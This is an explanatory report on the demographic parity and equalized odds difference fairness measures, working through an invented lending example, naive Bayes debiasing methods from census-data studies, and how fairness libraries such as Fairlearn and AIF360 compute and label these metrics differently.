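# Demographic parity and equalized odds difference: how the two fairness measures are defined, how they conflict, and how measurement choices change them

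## What is being measured: decisions, outcomes and groups

Demographic parity and equalized odds are statistical criteria for comparing how a decision procedure treats different groups. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives the favourable decision, such as loan approval. Equalized odds compares how often the procedure errs within each group. Researchers and auditors apply both to systems that screen job applicants, grant credit, assess prisoners for parole or select patients for extra care. They usually report each as a single number, a "difference", which is zero when the groups' rates are equal and grows as the rates move further apart.

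Similar fairness criteria appeared in research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification*. Demographic parity was already common in computer science papers when Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a better alternative.

Computing either measure takes at most three recorded facts about each person: the decision they received, the outcome that decision was meant to predict, and the group they belong to. Whoever does the measuring has to make a choice about each of these facts.

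### Decisions, scores and thresholds

A binary classifier is a rule that takes information about a person and returns 1 or 0. A lender's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return 1 to grant the loan or 0 to refuse it. The rule need not come from machine learning. *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A clinic that flags everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a binary classifier, though probably not a very accurate one.

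Most classifiers first compute a score, which is higher for people who seem more likely to have the outcome in question, and then compare it with a threshold. FICO credit scores, which American lenders use to judge creditworthiness, range from 300 to 850, and Hardt and colleagues give 620 as a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. With that cutoff, an applicant who scores 640 gets a 1 and one who scores 600 gets a 0.

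Language models can fill the same role. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) turned census, mortgage and hospital records into short texts, each ending in a question with two possible answer words. They converted the gap between the model's raw outputs for the two words to a score between 0 and 1, then applied a fixed threshold.

The threshold is part of the classifier. Two lenders who buy the same scores but set different cutoffs make different decisions, and fairness measures are computed from those decisions. Lowering a cutoff adds people to the accepted pool and removes nobody, so it cannot reduce the share of good borrowers who get loans or the share of bad borrowers who do.

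### Outcomes

The outcome label is the recorded fact that the decision tries to predict. For a loan, the obvious label is repayment, but someone has to choose how to define it. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003, the label covered all of a person's accounts over the next 18 to 24 months. Falling 90 days or more behind on any one of them counted as default. By that definition, people with a score of 620 had a default rate of 18%. The chance of default on an individual new loan at the same score was only about 2%. A lender could defend either figure as the default rate, but an auditor who switched from one label to the other would classify some of the same borrowers differently.

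Sometimes the label records a past decision rather than an outcome such as repayment. Zhang and Chu's mortgage records show only whether a past lender approved the application. A classifier that matches those labels perfectly reproduces earlier lending decisions, but it does not necessarily predict which borrowers would repay.

In what follows, a decision of 1 is the favourable one, and an outcome label of 1 marks the people the decision-maker is trying to find. For a loan, these are the people who would repay. The outcome itself can be bad. Zhang and Chu's hospital task is to flag patients at high risk of readmission, as a health system might when allocating extra support, so label 1 marks the patients who returned to hospital within 30 days.

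Machine learning writers call the value 1 "positive", but which outcome is coded as 1 varies between papers. Studies that predict loan default often treat default, rather than repayment, as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". *Classification* warns that this often causes confusion. Anyone comparing error rates across papers should first check which outcome each paper codes as 1.

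### Groups and the four counts

The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, whose values define the groups being compared. United States law protects race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among other categories. An auditor can also combine several characteristics, such as sex and age band, into one attribute with a value for each combination.

The auditor needs this attribute even if the classifier never uses it. Zhang and Chu measured gaps between groups in the same way for the census models, which took race and sex as inputs, and the mortgage models, which took none of the attributes under audit.

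With a binary decision and a binary label, every person falls into one of four cells of a table called the confusion matrix, which records the number of people in each cell. A true positive has label 1 and received the favourable decision. A false negative has label 1 and did not receive it. A false positive has label 0 and received it, and a true negative has label 0 and did not. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing classifiers, defines the four counts separately for each group and calculates error rates from them, which makes it possible to measure fairness between groups as well as accuracy.

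From here on, this report uses an invented example. A lender receives 1,800 loan applications from people in three groups, P, Q and R, and grants or refuses each one.

| Group | Applicants | Would repay, accepted (true positives) | Would repay, refused (false negatives) | Would not repay, accepted (false positives) | Would not repay, refused (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
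| Q | 400 | 180 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| R | 400 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 270 |

A real lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it would normally need another source of information to fill in the two "refused" columns, such as the applicants' record on debts elsewhere. In this example, whether the refused applicants would have repaid is assumed.

### The four rates

Groups differ in size, so we compare them using four rates instead of raw counts. Here, n is the number of people in a group, and TP, FN, FP and TN are its numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

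- The base rate, b = (TP + FN) / n, is the share of the group whose outcome label is 1.
- The selection rate, s = (TP + FP) / n, is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision.
- The true positive rate, T = TP / (TP + FN), is the share receiving the favourable decision among members whose label is 1.
- The false positive rate, F = FP / (FP + TN), is the share receiving the favourable decision among members whose label is 0.

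The last two often appear in the literature as TPR and FPR, for instance in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a comparison of such measures.

The denominators are where mistakes creep in. The base rate and selection rate divide by the whole group, while T divides by the repayers alone and F by the non-repayers alone. For group R, the lender accepted 60 + 30 = 90 people out of 400, so s is .225. Of the 100 who would repay it accepted 60, so T is .60. Of the 300 who would not, it accepted 30, so F is .10. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives:

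| Group | Base rate b | Selection rate s | True positive rate T | False positive rate F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | .50 | .50 | .80 | .20 |
| Q | .50 | .60 | .90 | .30 |
| R | .25 | .225 | .60 | .10 |

An applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of getting the loan in group Q and a 60% chance in group R. Accuracy alone would barely show this gap. The lender's decision matches the outcome for 80% of applicants in P, 80% in Q and 82.5% in R, so its accuracy is highest for R. This is because most people in R would not repay, and the lender refuses nearly all of them. It also refuses 40% of R's repayers, but they are a minority of the group, so these mistakes have little effect on its overall accuracy for R.

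Pooling the groups hides the difference too. Across all 1,800 applicants, T is .80 and F is .19, close to the figures for P alone, because more than half of the applicants are in P. Weerts's *Group Fairness Metrics*, a course text, treats group measures as a form of disaggregated analysis, which means computing a statistic for each group and then looking at how much it varies. In the text's synthetic hiring data, the overall selection rate is 19%, but the rate is 23% for men, 15% for women and 11% for non-binary applicants.

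A classifier's selection rate can differ from the rate at which people have the outcome, even when the classifier ranks people fairly well. In group P the two rates are equal, with b and s both at .50. One of Zhang and Chu's language models, asked to predict who was employed, gave the employed person the higher score in about 82% of possible pairings of an employed with a non-employed person. But the threshold of 0.5 was too high for the model's scores, so it selected only 0.094% of the 75,763 people in the test (about 71), although 45.4% of them had jobs.

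### How the rates fit together

The four rates are not independent of one another. Everyone who receives the favourable decision has either label 1 or label 0, so the number selected is the sum of the true positives and the false positives. A group of n people contains bn people with label 1, of whom a share T are selected, and (1 − b)n people with label 0, of whom a share F are selected. Therefore

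sn = T × bn + F × (1 − b)n,

and dividing by n gives

**s = bT + (1 − b)F.**

This is the law of total probability applied to one group. For R it gives .25 × .60 + .75 × .10 = .15 + .075 = .225, as in the table. For Q it gives .50 × .90 + .50 × .30 = .60.

The selection rate is an average of the two conditional rates, weighted by the base rate, and can be written as s = F + b(T − F). If a classifier favours people with label 1, T exceeds F, so a group with a larger share of these people has a higher selection rate, even though the classifier selects repayers at the same rate T in every group and non-repayers at the same rate F.

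*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) isolates this effect with an invented parole example of 1,000 women, half of whom succeed on parole, and 1,500 men, a third of whom do. For both sexes the algorithm predicts success for 60% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail. (The paper codes failure as the positive class; these figures restate its table with success as 1.) The identity gives a predicted success rate of .50 × .60 + .50 × .40 = .50 for women and ⅓ × .60 + ⅔ × .40 ≈ .47 for men. The two groups differ only in the number of people who fail, and this alone produces the gap of about three percentage points. The gap is small because the algorithm is weak, with a T − F of only .20. With the lender's figures for group P, where T − F is .60, the same difference in base rates would produce a gap of ten points.

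### The two criteria

Demographic parity holds when the selection rate s is the same in every group. Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F are each the same in every group. The lender in the example meets neither condition. Equalized odds uses only decisions, outcomes and groups, and demographic parity uses only decisions and groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, describes demographic parity as a comparison of predictions that ignores true values. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this type "oblivious" because they ignore which features went into a score and how the score was built. An outsider can therefore check a proprietary credit score without knowing how it works, given the twelve counts in the lender's table or their equivalent. But two lenders with identical counts get identical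 results, even if one refused people out of prejudice and the other did not.

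## Computing demographic parity

The demographic parity difference between two groups is one group's selection rate minus the other's. For the lender's groups P and R, that is .50 − .225 = .275, or 27.5 percentage points.

The criterion behind the number is a statement about probability. Write D for the decision and A for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires D to be statistically independent of A, which means that learning an applicant's group should not change the probability that they get the loan. For a yes-or-no decision and these two groups, that comes to

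Pr(D = 1 | A = P) = Pr(D = 1 | A = R),

where the bar means "given that". *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) gives both versions, equal rates for binary decisions and independence for predictions in general. Independence is more demanding when the prediction is a score. Two groups might have equal selection rates at a cutoff of 620 and unequal rates at 700. The decisions at 620 would then satisfy the criterion, but the scores would not.

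Demographic parity can also be checked by comparing each group's share of the people accepted with its share of the applicants. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that these shares match for every group exactly when selection rates are equal. Leaving Q aside, R makes up 29% of applicants (400 of 1,400) but only 15% of the people accepted (90 of 590).

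### The dependency and the discrimination score

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*, used this subtraction to measure how much predictions depend on a binary attribute, and called the result the "dependency". In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women have the favourable label, so the dependency is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%. The paper's introduction and formal definition subtract in opposite orders, so the same ten people could score +40% or −40%.

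Half of the ten are women and 60% have the favourable label, so if sex and label were independent, 30% of the ten would be women with the favourable label. The actual figure is 20%. Reweighing, the remedy in the 2009 paper, divides the expected share by the observed share for each combination of sex and label and uses the result as a training weight. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) works through an example with the same counts. Each woman with the favourable label gets a weight of .30/.20 = 1.5 and each man with it gets .75, while the weights for the unfavourable label are about .67 for women and 2 for men. After weighting, both sexes have a favourable rate of 60%.

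In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) call the same measure the "discrimination score". It subtracts the disadvantaged group's rate from the favoured group's, so a negative score means that the group presumed to be favoured has the lower rate. Many later definitions drop the sign. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), for instance, requires the absolute value of the difference to stay below a chosen tolerance.

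The score is the difference in base rates when computed from a dataset's recorded labels, and the difference in selection rates when computed from a classifier's decisions. Only the difference in selection rates is the demographic parity difference. For P and R, the base rates differ by .50 − .25 = .25 and the selection rates differ by .275, so the lender's decisions widen the gap slightly. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would still have a gap of .25, because its selection rates would equal the base rates.

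Some authors divide the selection rates instead of subtracting them. The ratio of R's rate to P's is .225/.50 = .45, and a ratio of 1 would mean parity. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives .8 as the usual minimum, based on an American rule of thumb for employment. The difference and the ratio can rank classifiers differently. Selection rates of .02 and .01 differ by only one percentage point, yet members of one group are twice as likely to be selected.

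With a third group, the usual difference is the largest rate minus the smallest. For the lender, that is Q's .60 minus R's .225, or .375. In *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022), the user first marks certain groups as privileged, and the score is the highest rate among those groups minus the lowest rate among the others. If the user marks only P, the score is P's .50 minus R's .225, or .275, and Q's higher rate does not affect it.

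### Where the names come from

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists six names for the criterion: statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. "Group fairness" is best avoided because many authors use it for every criterion that compares groups, including equalized odds.

Later authors usually credit the term "statistical parity" to Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), though that paper may not have been the first to use it. The origin of "demographic parity" is less clear. *Algorithmic Fairness* cites papers from 2018 and 2020 for it, but Hardt and colleagues had already criticised the idea under that name in 2016.

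### Naive Bayes and the census data

The 2010 paper tested its methods on naive Bayes, a simple classifier. Naive Bayes scores each outcome by multiplying how common it is by one probability for each recorded fact about the person. It is called "naive" because it treats those facts as unrelated once the outcome is known.

*Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (Verwer and Calders, 2013) gives an example with 100 people, 30 of whom have a high income. A third of the high earners are women and a third stopped at high school. Among the low earners, 43% are women and 57% stopped at high school. For a woman with a high school education, a classifier computes .3 × .33 × .33 = .033 for high income and .7 × .43 × .57 = .172 for low income. The first number is 16% of their sum, which is less than half, so the classifier predicts a low income.

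For real data, the researchers used an American census extract that records whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do, a gap of .19. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) restates the results of the 2010 experiment. The gap in the trained classifier's predictions was about .34, and it was still .28 after the researchers removed sex from the data and trained again.

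Kamishima and colleagues attribute the wider gap after training to the fact that most learning methods favor simple rules. High-earning women are a small minority of the records, so a method that ignores rare patterns will tend to ignore them.

The independence assumption is another likely cause. If a second column in the census data repeated each person's sex under another name, naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice. With the training counts in Verwer and Calders's chapter, its estimated probability of a high income, given sex alone, would fall from 11% to 5% for women and rise from 31% to 38% for men. Marital role and occupation aren't perfect copies of sex, but they overlap with it, and the classifier counts each as independent evidence.

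The size of the increase depends on the set-up. Verwer and Calders ran a similar experiment for the 2013 chapter and published the counts for a test set of 5,421 women and 10,860 men:

| | Women with high income | Men with high income | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incomes | 10.9% | 30.0% | .19 | .36 |
| Naive Bayes, threshold .5 | 6.0% | 19.6% | .14 | .31 |
| Naive Bayes, lower threshold | 8.5% | 31.7% | .23 | .27 |
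| Lower threshold, sex removed | 9.6% | 31.2% | .22 | .31 |

At the standard threshold, the difference falls from .19 to .14, but the ratio worsens from .36 to .31. The classifier predicts a high income for only 15% of people, although 24% have one, and lower rates in all groups leave less room for a difference between them. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier predicts a high income for 24% of people raises the difference to .23.

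That is still well short of .34, and the chapter does not explain why. The difference may come from the handling of numeric columns such as age. Kamishima and colleagues describe the 2010 procedure as sorting these into bands, whereas many naive Bayes programs fit a bell curve to them. The gap also depends on the classifier. Kamiran and colleagues trained an ordinary decision tree on the census data and did not give it anyone's sex at prediction time. Its predictions had a gap of .17, slightly below the gap in the recorded incomes. So training does not always widen the gap, but hiding the attribute did not come close to removing it in any of these experiments.

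### Why dropping the attribute leaves a gap

A classifier that never receives the protected attribute can still select groups at different rates if it uses features correlated with that attribute. Suppose a lender ignores group membership and approves everyone who lives north of a river and nobody who lives south of it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another live in the north, the selection rates are .80 and .20. The demographic parity difference is .60, even though applicants on the same side of the river get the same decision regardless of group.

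Researchers call this the red-lining effect, after American banks' practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where they would not lend. In the census data, the column for a person's role in the household includes "husband" and "wife", which reveal the person's sex. Verwer and Calders changed every "wife" to "husband" before training the version without sex, but the gap still barely changed, because occupation and other columns carry some of the same information. Kamiran and colleagues give a similar example from German credit records, where deleting age has little effect because home ownership predicts it well.

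Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) make this point formally in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*. Suppose that the decision and the protected attribute each equal X, some fact about a person, plus unrelated random noise. The decision and the attribute are then independent among people with the same X, but correlated across the whole population because both depend on X. Deleting the attribute ensures independence only among people who are otherwise alike, whereas demographic parity requires it across the whole population.

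This effect can occur without anyone intending it. The same paper cites Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising, in which searches for first names more common among people of African descent brought up more advertisements mentioning arrest records. The system had no information about race and chose the advertisements that people had clicked on.

Deleting every column related to the attribute would close the gap, but it would also discard a lot of useful information. Occupation, for example, is related to sex, but it is also one of the more useful things to know about a loan applicant. Calders and Verwer therefore kept the attribute and used it to correct the classifier.

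### Three ways to correct the classifier

**Adjusting the decision probability.** An ordinary naive Bayes model stores how common each income class is, and how common each sex is within each class. Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *That’s Not Fair*, a student project at Carleton College that rebuilt the 2010 methods, explain that the altered model stores how common each sex is, and how common each class is within each sex. In symbols, Pr(A) × Pr(C | A) replaces Pr(C) × Pr(A | C), where C is the income class. The two products are equal, so nothing changes at first. But the model now has a separate probability of high income for women and for men, which a program can adjust in a loop:

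1. Classify the training data and compute the discrimination score. Stop if it is zero or below.
2. If the classifier has given out fewer favourable predictions than there are favourable labels in the data, move some women from the low-income count to the high-income count. The number to move is 1% of the low-earning men.
3. Otherwise, move some men from the high-income count to the low-income count. The number to move is 1% of the high-earning women.
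4. Recalculate the probabilities from the new counts and start again.

Verwer and Calders's training data has 1,179 high-earning women, 9,592 low-earning women and 15,128 low-earning men. One pass through step 2 moves 151 women from the low-earning count to the high-earning count, which raises the stored probability for women from 10.9% to 12.4%. The program changes only these counts, not the underlying records. Alternating between steps 2 and 3 keeps the overall number of favourable predictions close to its starting value. The loop does not always end, so Kamishima and colleagues added a rule that stops it before any count goes negative.

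Raising the stored probability for women multiplies every woman's odds by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for women. The 2013 chapter describes the method in terms of thresholds, which both start at .5, and the program lowers the women's or raises the men's by .01 at a time. One can also calculate in advance how many decisions must change. In the third row of the census table, 3,907 people receive the favourable prediction. To keep that total and give both sexes the same rate, 838 men would have to lose it and 838 women gain it.

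These changes have a large effect on the classifier's mistakes. Before the adjustment, it wrongly assigned a low income to 54% of the high-earning women in the test set and 32% of the high-earning men. After Verwer and Calders moved the thresholds until the gap was zero, the figures were 17% for women and 54% for men. They argue that the recorded incomes are a product of discrimination and so are a poor standard for judging mistakes. When they corrected the labels for this, the figures were 53% for women and 54% for men. This result depends heavily on their assumptions that men and women would have equal rates of high income in a fair world and that discrimination occurs at random.

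**One model per group.** Changing a classifier's threshold doesn't stop it from using other columns as proxies for sex. Calders and Verwer's next method splits the data by sex and trains a separate naive Bayes model on each part. A model trained only on women cannot learn that women earn less than men, so it uses occupation only to predict differences in income among women. The two models still start from different base rates, so the predictions still favour men, and the same loop is needed to close the gap.

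**A latent unbiased label.** The third method tries to infer the labels that people would have had without discrimination. Nobody recorded these labels, so the model treats them as a latent variable. It assumes that the unbiased label is independent of sex, and that discrimination then changed some labels at random, at a rate that depends only on the person's sex and unbiased label.

Verwer and Calders illustrate this with 50 women, 20 of whom have a recorded high income, and 50 men, 40 of whom do. Overall, 60% have a recorded high income, so without discrimination 30 women and 30 men should. Ten of the women recorded as low earners should therefore have the high label, and ten of the men recorded as high earners should have the low label. Discrimination must have changed the labels of a third of the 30 women who deserved the high label and half of the 20 men who deserved the low one.

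The arithmetic gives only the number of wrong labels, so the method estimates whose labels are wrong using expectation maximization, a standard procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables. The program starts with a guess at the model's probabilities and uses it to calculate how likely each person is to have a favourable unbiased label. It then re-estimates the probabilities as though those likelihoods were real data, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Women recorded as high earners and men recorded as low earners keep their labels throughout, since changing them could only add to the discrimination.

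The latent-label method models most explicitly how the bias arose, but it did badly in the 2010 experiments. It did not reliably reach a good solution, and later rounds often had a larger gap and lower accuracy than earlier ones. Training one model per group and then running the loop worked best, reaching a gap of zero while keeping accuracy high. Boulitsakis-Logothetis later extended this approach to any number of groups. In the extended version, each pass of the loop adjusts whichever group currently has the highest or lowest rate.

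Kamishima and colleagues (2017) suggest a reason for the loop's success. It measures the gap in the classifier's decisions, while many rival methods try to equalise the probabilities the classifier assigns. Groups can have the same average probability but different selection rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a probability of .45, while in another group half have .10 and half have .80. Both groups average .45, but a threshold of .5 selects nobody from the first and half of the second. When the researchers modified two rival methods to work on decisions instead, the remaining gaps became much smaller.

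## Computing the equalized odds difference

Equalized odds compares two rates across groups, so measuring it takes two subtractions. Groups P and R have true positive rates of .80 and .60, a gap of .20. Their false positive rates are .20 and .10, a gap of .10. The most common convention reports the larger gap, which makes the equalized odds difference .20. Other conventions in current software give .15 or −.15 for the same decisions.

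### The condition

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as a form of independence. The decision D must be independent of the group A, as in demographic parity, but only given the outcome label Y. For someone who already knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group should not change the probability that the applicant gets the loan. In symbols, for every group a, decision d and outcome y,

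Pr(D = d | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(D = d | Y = y).

When D and Y each have two values, this reduces to two equalities between any two groups. Among people with the same outcome, the probabilities of acceptance and refusal add up to 1, so groups with equal acceptance rates also have equal refusal rates. Only D = 1 needs checking, once for each outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | A = P, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | A = R, Y = 1)

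Pr(D = 1 | A = P, Y = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = R, Y = 0)

The top line equates the groups' true positive rates T, and the bottom line equates their false positive rates F. The lender wrongly refuses a share 1 − T of repayers, so this share must also be equal across groups.

Under equalized odds, the decision can be related to group only through the outcome. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would fail demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds, with T = 1 and F = 0 in every group. A lender who approved everyone would also satisfy equalized odds, with T = F = 1, so satisfying it does not show that a lender's decisions are accurate.

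The name "equalized odds difference" is slightly misleading because the measure subtracts probabilities, not odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a repayer's odds of getting the loan are .80/.20, or 4 to 1, in group P and 1.5 to 1 in group R. Equal probabilities do imply equal odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives other names for the equalized odds condition, including "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment", and uses "predictive equality" for the half that concerns false positives.

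### Equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but that chance may differ by group for people who would default. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in T, which is .20 for P and R.

The equal opportunity difference depends on which outcome the analyst codes as 1. If an analyst of the same loans codes default as 1 and refusal as 1, the true positive rate becomes the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, which is .80 in P and .90 in R. The equal opportunity difference falls from .20 to .10, although the lender's decisions are the same. The larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates is still .20, because the new coding only swaps the two gaps.

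### Scores and ROC curves

A score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of group given the outcome. Analysts usually examine this by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. For each threshold, they compute the group's false positive rate F and true positive rate T, then plot F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical. These points trace the curve.

If the threshold is above everyone's score, the lender accepts nobody and the point is at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the point moves up when the lender accepts more repayers and right when it accepts more non-repayers, ending at (1, 1). A good score produces a curve that climbs steeply at first, because the people with the highest scores are mostly repayers. A score unrelated to repayment produces a diagonal line, on which T equals F.

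The score satisfies equalized odds if the groups' curves coincide and each threshold falls at the same point on all of them. Applying any single threshold to everyone then gives decisions that also satisfy equalized odds. As with demographic parity, equal rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another.

Two groups can have ROC curves of the same shape and still have different true and false positive rates at the same cutoff. Suppose a score satisfies equalized odds, and then a credit bureau subtracts 50 points from everyone in one group. The ranking within that group is unchanged, so its curve stays the same. But a cutoff of 620 now has the effect on that group that a cutoff of 670 had before, so both its rates fall or stay the same. Hardt and colleagues call the curves "identical" when each threshold gives the same point on both, and "matching" when only the shapes agree.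 ROC plots often leave out the thresholds, so a reader may be unable to tell which kind they show.

The area under the curve, a common summary of how well a score ranks people, has the same limitation, since it would be equal for the two groups both before and after the bureau's change. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, therefore reports the gap in area under the curve separately from the equalized odds difference.

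The three groups in the running example may share one curve. Their points, (.10, .60) for R, (.20, .80) for P and (.30, .90) for Q, would all fit on a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. If so, the lender's score ranks applicants equally well in every group, but the cutoff is in effect strictest for R and most lenient for Q. Each group could also have a different curve. The twelve counts give only one point per group, so we can't tell from them which is true.

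### From two gaps to one number

Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds as a condition that a classifier either meets or fails. They did not propose a "difference", although later papers sometimes cite them for one. For example, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) credits them with the larger-gap formula. In real classifiers, the two gaps are almost never both exactly zero, so an auditor who wants one number for the size of the violation needs a rule for combining them.

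By default, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest T across all groups from the largest, does the same for F, and returns the greater difference. For the lender's three groups, the differences are .90 − .60 = .30 for T and .30 − .10 = .20 for F, so the function returns .30. An optional setting compares each group with the whole population instead of with the other groups. Pooled T is .80 and pooled F is .19. R's T of .60 differs most from its pooled rate, so the function returns .80 − .60 = .20.

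In R, yardstick's *Equalized odds* function also takes the worst case, but it uses sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is T and specificity is 1 − F, so the gaps are the same size.

When the equalized odds difference is defined as the larger of the two gaps, it is zero only if equalized odds holds, and neither gap can exceed it. Its drawback is that the smaller gap has no effect. If the lender removed the false positive gap between P and R but left the true positive gap unchanged, the equalized odds difference would still be .20.

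Fairlearn's other option is the mean of the two absolute gaps. For P and R this is (.20 + .10)/2 = .15. The mean also reaches zero only when both gaps do, and it responds to changes in either one. It is always between half the worst case and the full worst case, so an auditor who switches to the mean can cut the reported figure by up to half without any change in the decisions. An older version of Fairlearn offered only the worst case.

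AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, offers both of these rules and a signed average. The user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and `average_odds_difference` subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the two signed gaps. With R as the unprivileged group, the gaps are −.20 and −.10 and the average is −.15. The minus sign shows that R has the lower rates, which the other two rules don't show. Holistic AI's `holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff` uses the same formula, and its documentation describes values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable.

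Fairlearn also has a ratio version. For both T and F, it divides the smallest rate by the largest and, by default, returns the lower of the two ratios. For P and R, the ratios are .60/.80 = .75 and .10/.20 = .50, so the result is .50. The false positive rates determine this result, whereas the true positive rates determined the difference.

### When the gaps cancel

If the two gaps have opposite signs, they can cancel when averaged. Suppose a second lender has two groups, V and W, with T = .80 and F = .20 in V, and T = .90 and F = .10 in W. W's true positive rate is .10 higher than V's, and its false positive rate is .10 lower. The worst case is .10, but the signed average is (.10 − .10)/2 = 0, even though the lender misjudges 20% of V's applicants and only 10% of W's.

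Much larger gaps can also cancel. If a lender judged one group perfectly (T = 1, F = 0) and tossed a coin for everyone in the other (T = F = .50), the signed average would be zero, but the worst case would be .50.

Equalized odds guarantees a signed average of zero, but the converse is not true. AIF360's documentation for the signed average nevertheless describes a value of 0 as indicating "equality of odds". In April 2024, a user called the metric "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation" in the title of an issue opened with AIF360's developers.

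The identity s = bT + (1 − b)F gives a better interpretation of the signed average. With a base rate of one half, the selection rate is (T + F)/2, so the signed average is the demographic parity difference that two groups would have if half the people in each would repay and the lender kept its current T and F for each group. For P and R, these hypothetical selection rates are .50 and .35, and the difference, R minus P, is −.15. This is a reasonable way to compare how favourable the decisions are to each group once differences in base rates are removed, but it does not test whether the error rates are equal.

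Fairlearn's developers debated these rules in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, where Ian Eisenberg proposed adding an average to the library. Eisenberg had seen the measure discussed, possibly because AIF360 included it, and thought it would suit people who cared equally about both rates. His version ignored the signs of the two differences. Reviewer Miro Dudík pointed out that AIF360's function of the same name lets them "cancel out". This surprised another developer, since people look at the two rates separately, instead of at overall accuracy, to stop one from offsetting the other.

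One developer also objected to averaging in general, because a very low false positive rate might make up for a very high false negative rate. That developer usually advises reporting the two rates separately so that any trade-off is visible. The group adopted Dudík's suggestion to keep the existing function, with the worst case as the default and the mean as an option. The mean option ignores signs, so opposite gaps cannot cancel, but a small gap still lowers the result when the other gap is large.

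Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for another library, gives a formula for "average odds" that reverses the order of subtraction for the true positive rates only. The formula therefore equals half the gap between the groups in T − F. T − F is .60 in both P and Q, so the formula gives zero, even though Q's applicants are more likely than P's to get a loan whether or not they would repay.

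The table applies the four rules to three pairs of groups. Each gap is the second group's rate minus the first's. The second group is the "unprivileged" group in AIF360 and "group 1" in Fidelity's formula.

| | P and R | P and Q | V and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in T | −.20 | +.10 | +.10 |
| Gap in F | −.10 | +.10 | −.10 |
| Worst case | .20 | .10 | .10 |
| Mean, ignoring signs | .15 | .10 | .10 |
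| Signed average | −.15 | +.10 | 0 |
| Fidelity's average odds | +.05 | 0 | −.10 |

### What "EOD" stands for

Many papers report an "EOD" figure without repeating the formula beside it, but the abbreviation has two meanings. *KAISEN* and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) use it for the equalized odds difference, calculated as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. *FairRF* (2026) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use it for the equal opportunity difference, which leaves out false positives.

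Readers often can't tell from the value alone which measure was reported, because the equal opportunity difference and the worst-case equalized odds difference are equal whenever the true positive gap is at least as large as the false positive gap. The two are equal for every pair of groups in the lender example. When the false positive gap is larger, the equal opportunity difference is the smaller of the two.

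Results from Kenfack and colleagues show how much confusing the two measures could matter. They tested models on 120 prediction tasks drawn from American survey data. XGBoost, a standard method with no fairness correction, had an average equal opportunity difference of .097 and an average equalized odds difference of .144. One version of their own model, trained to reduce gaps between groups, had an average equalized odds difference of .098. If one paper had reported the .097 and another the .098, both as "EOD", the two models would have looked about equally fair.

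Even when a paper gives the measure's full name, readers can't be sure which formula it used. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models to compare methods for reducing unfairness, and used "Equalized Odds Difference (EOD)" as one of two fairness measures. Their printed formula is the largest T minus the smallest, with no false positive term. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the code used the same formula, their findings about equalized odds are actually about equal opportunity.

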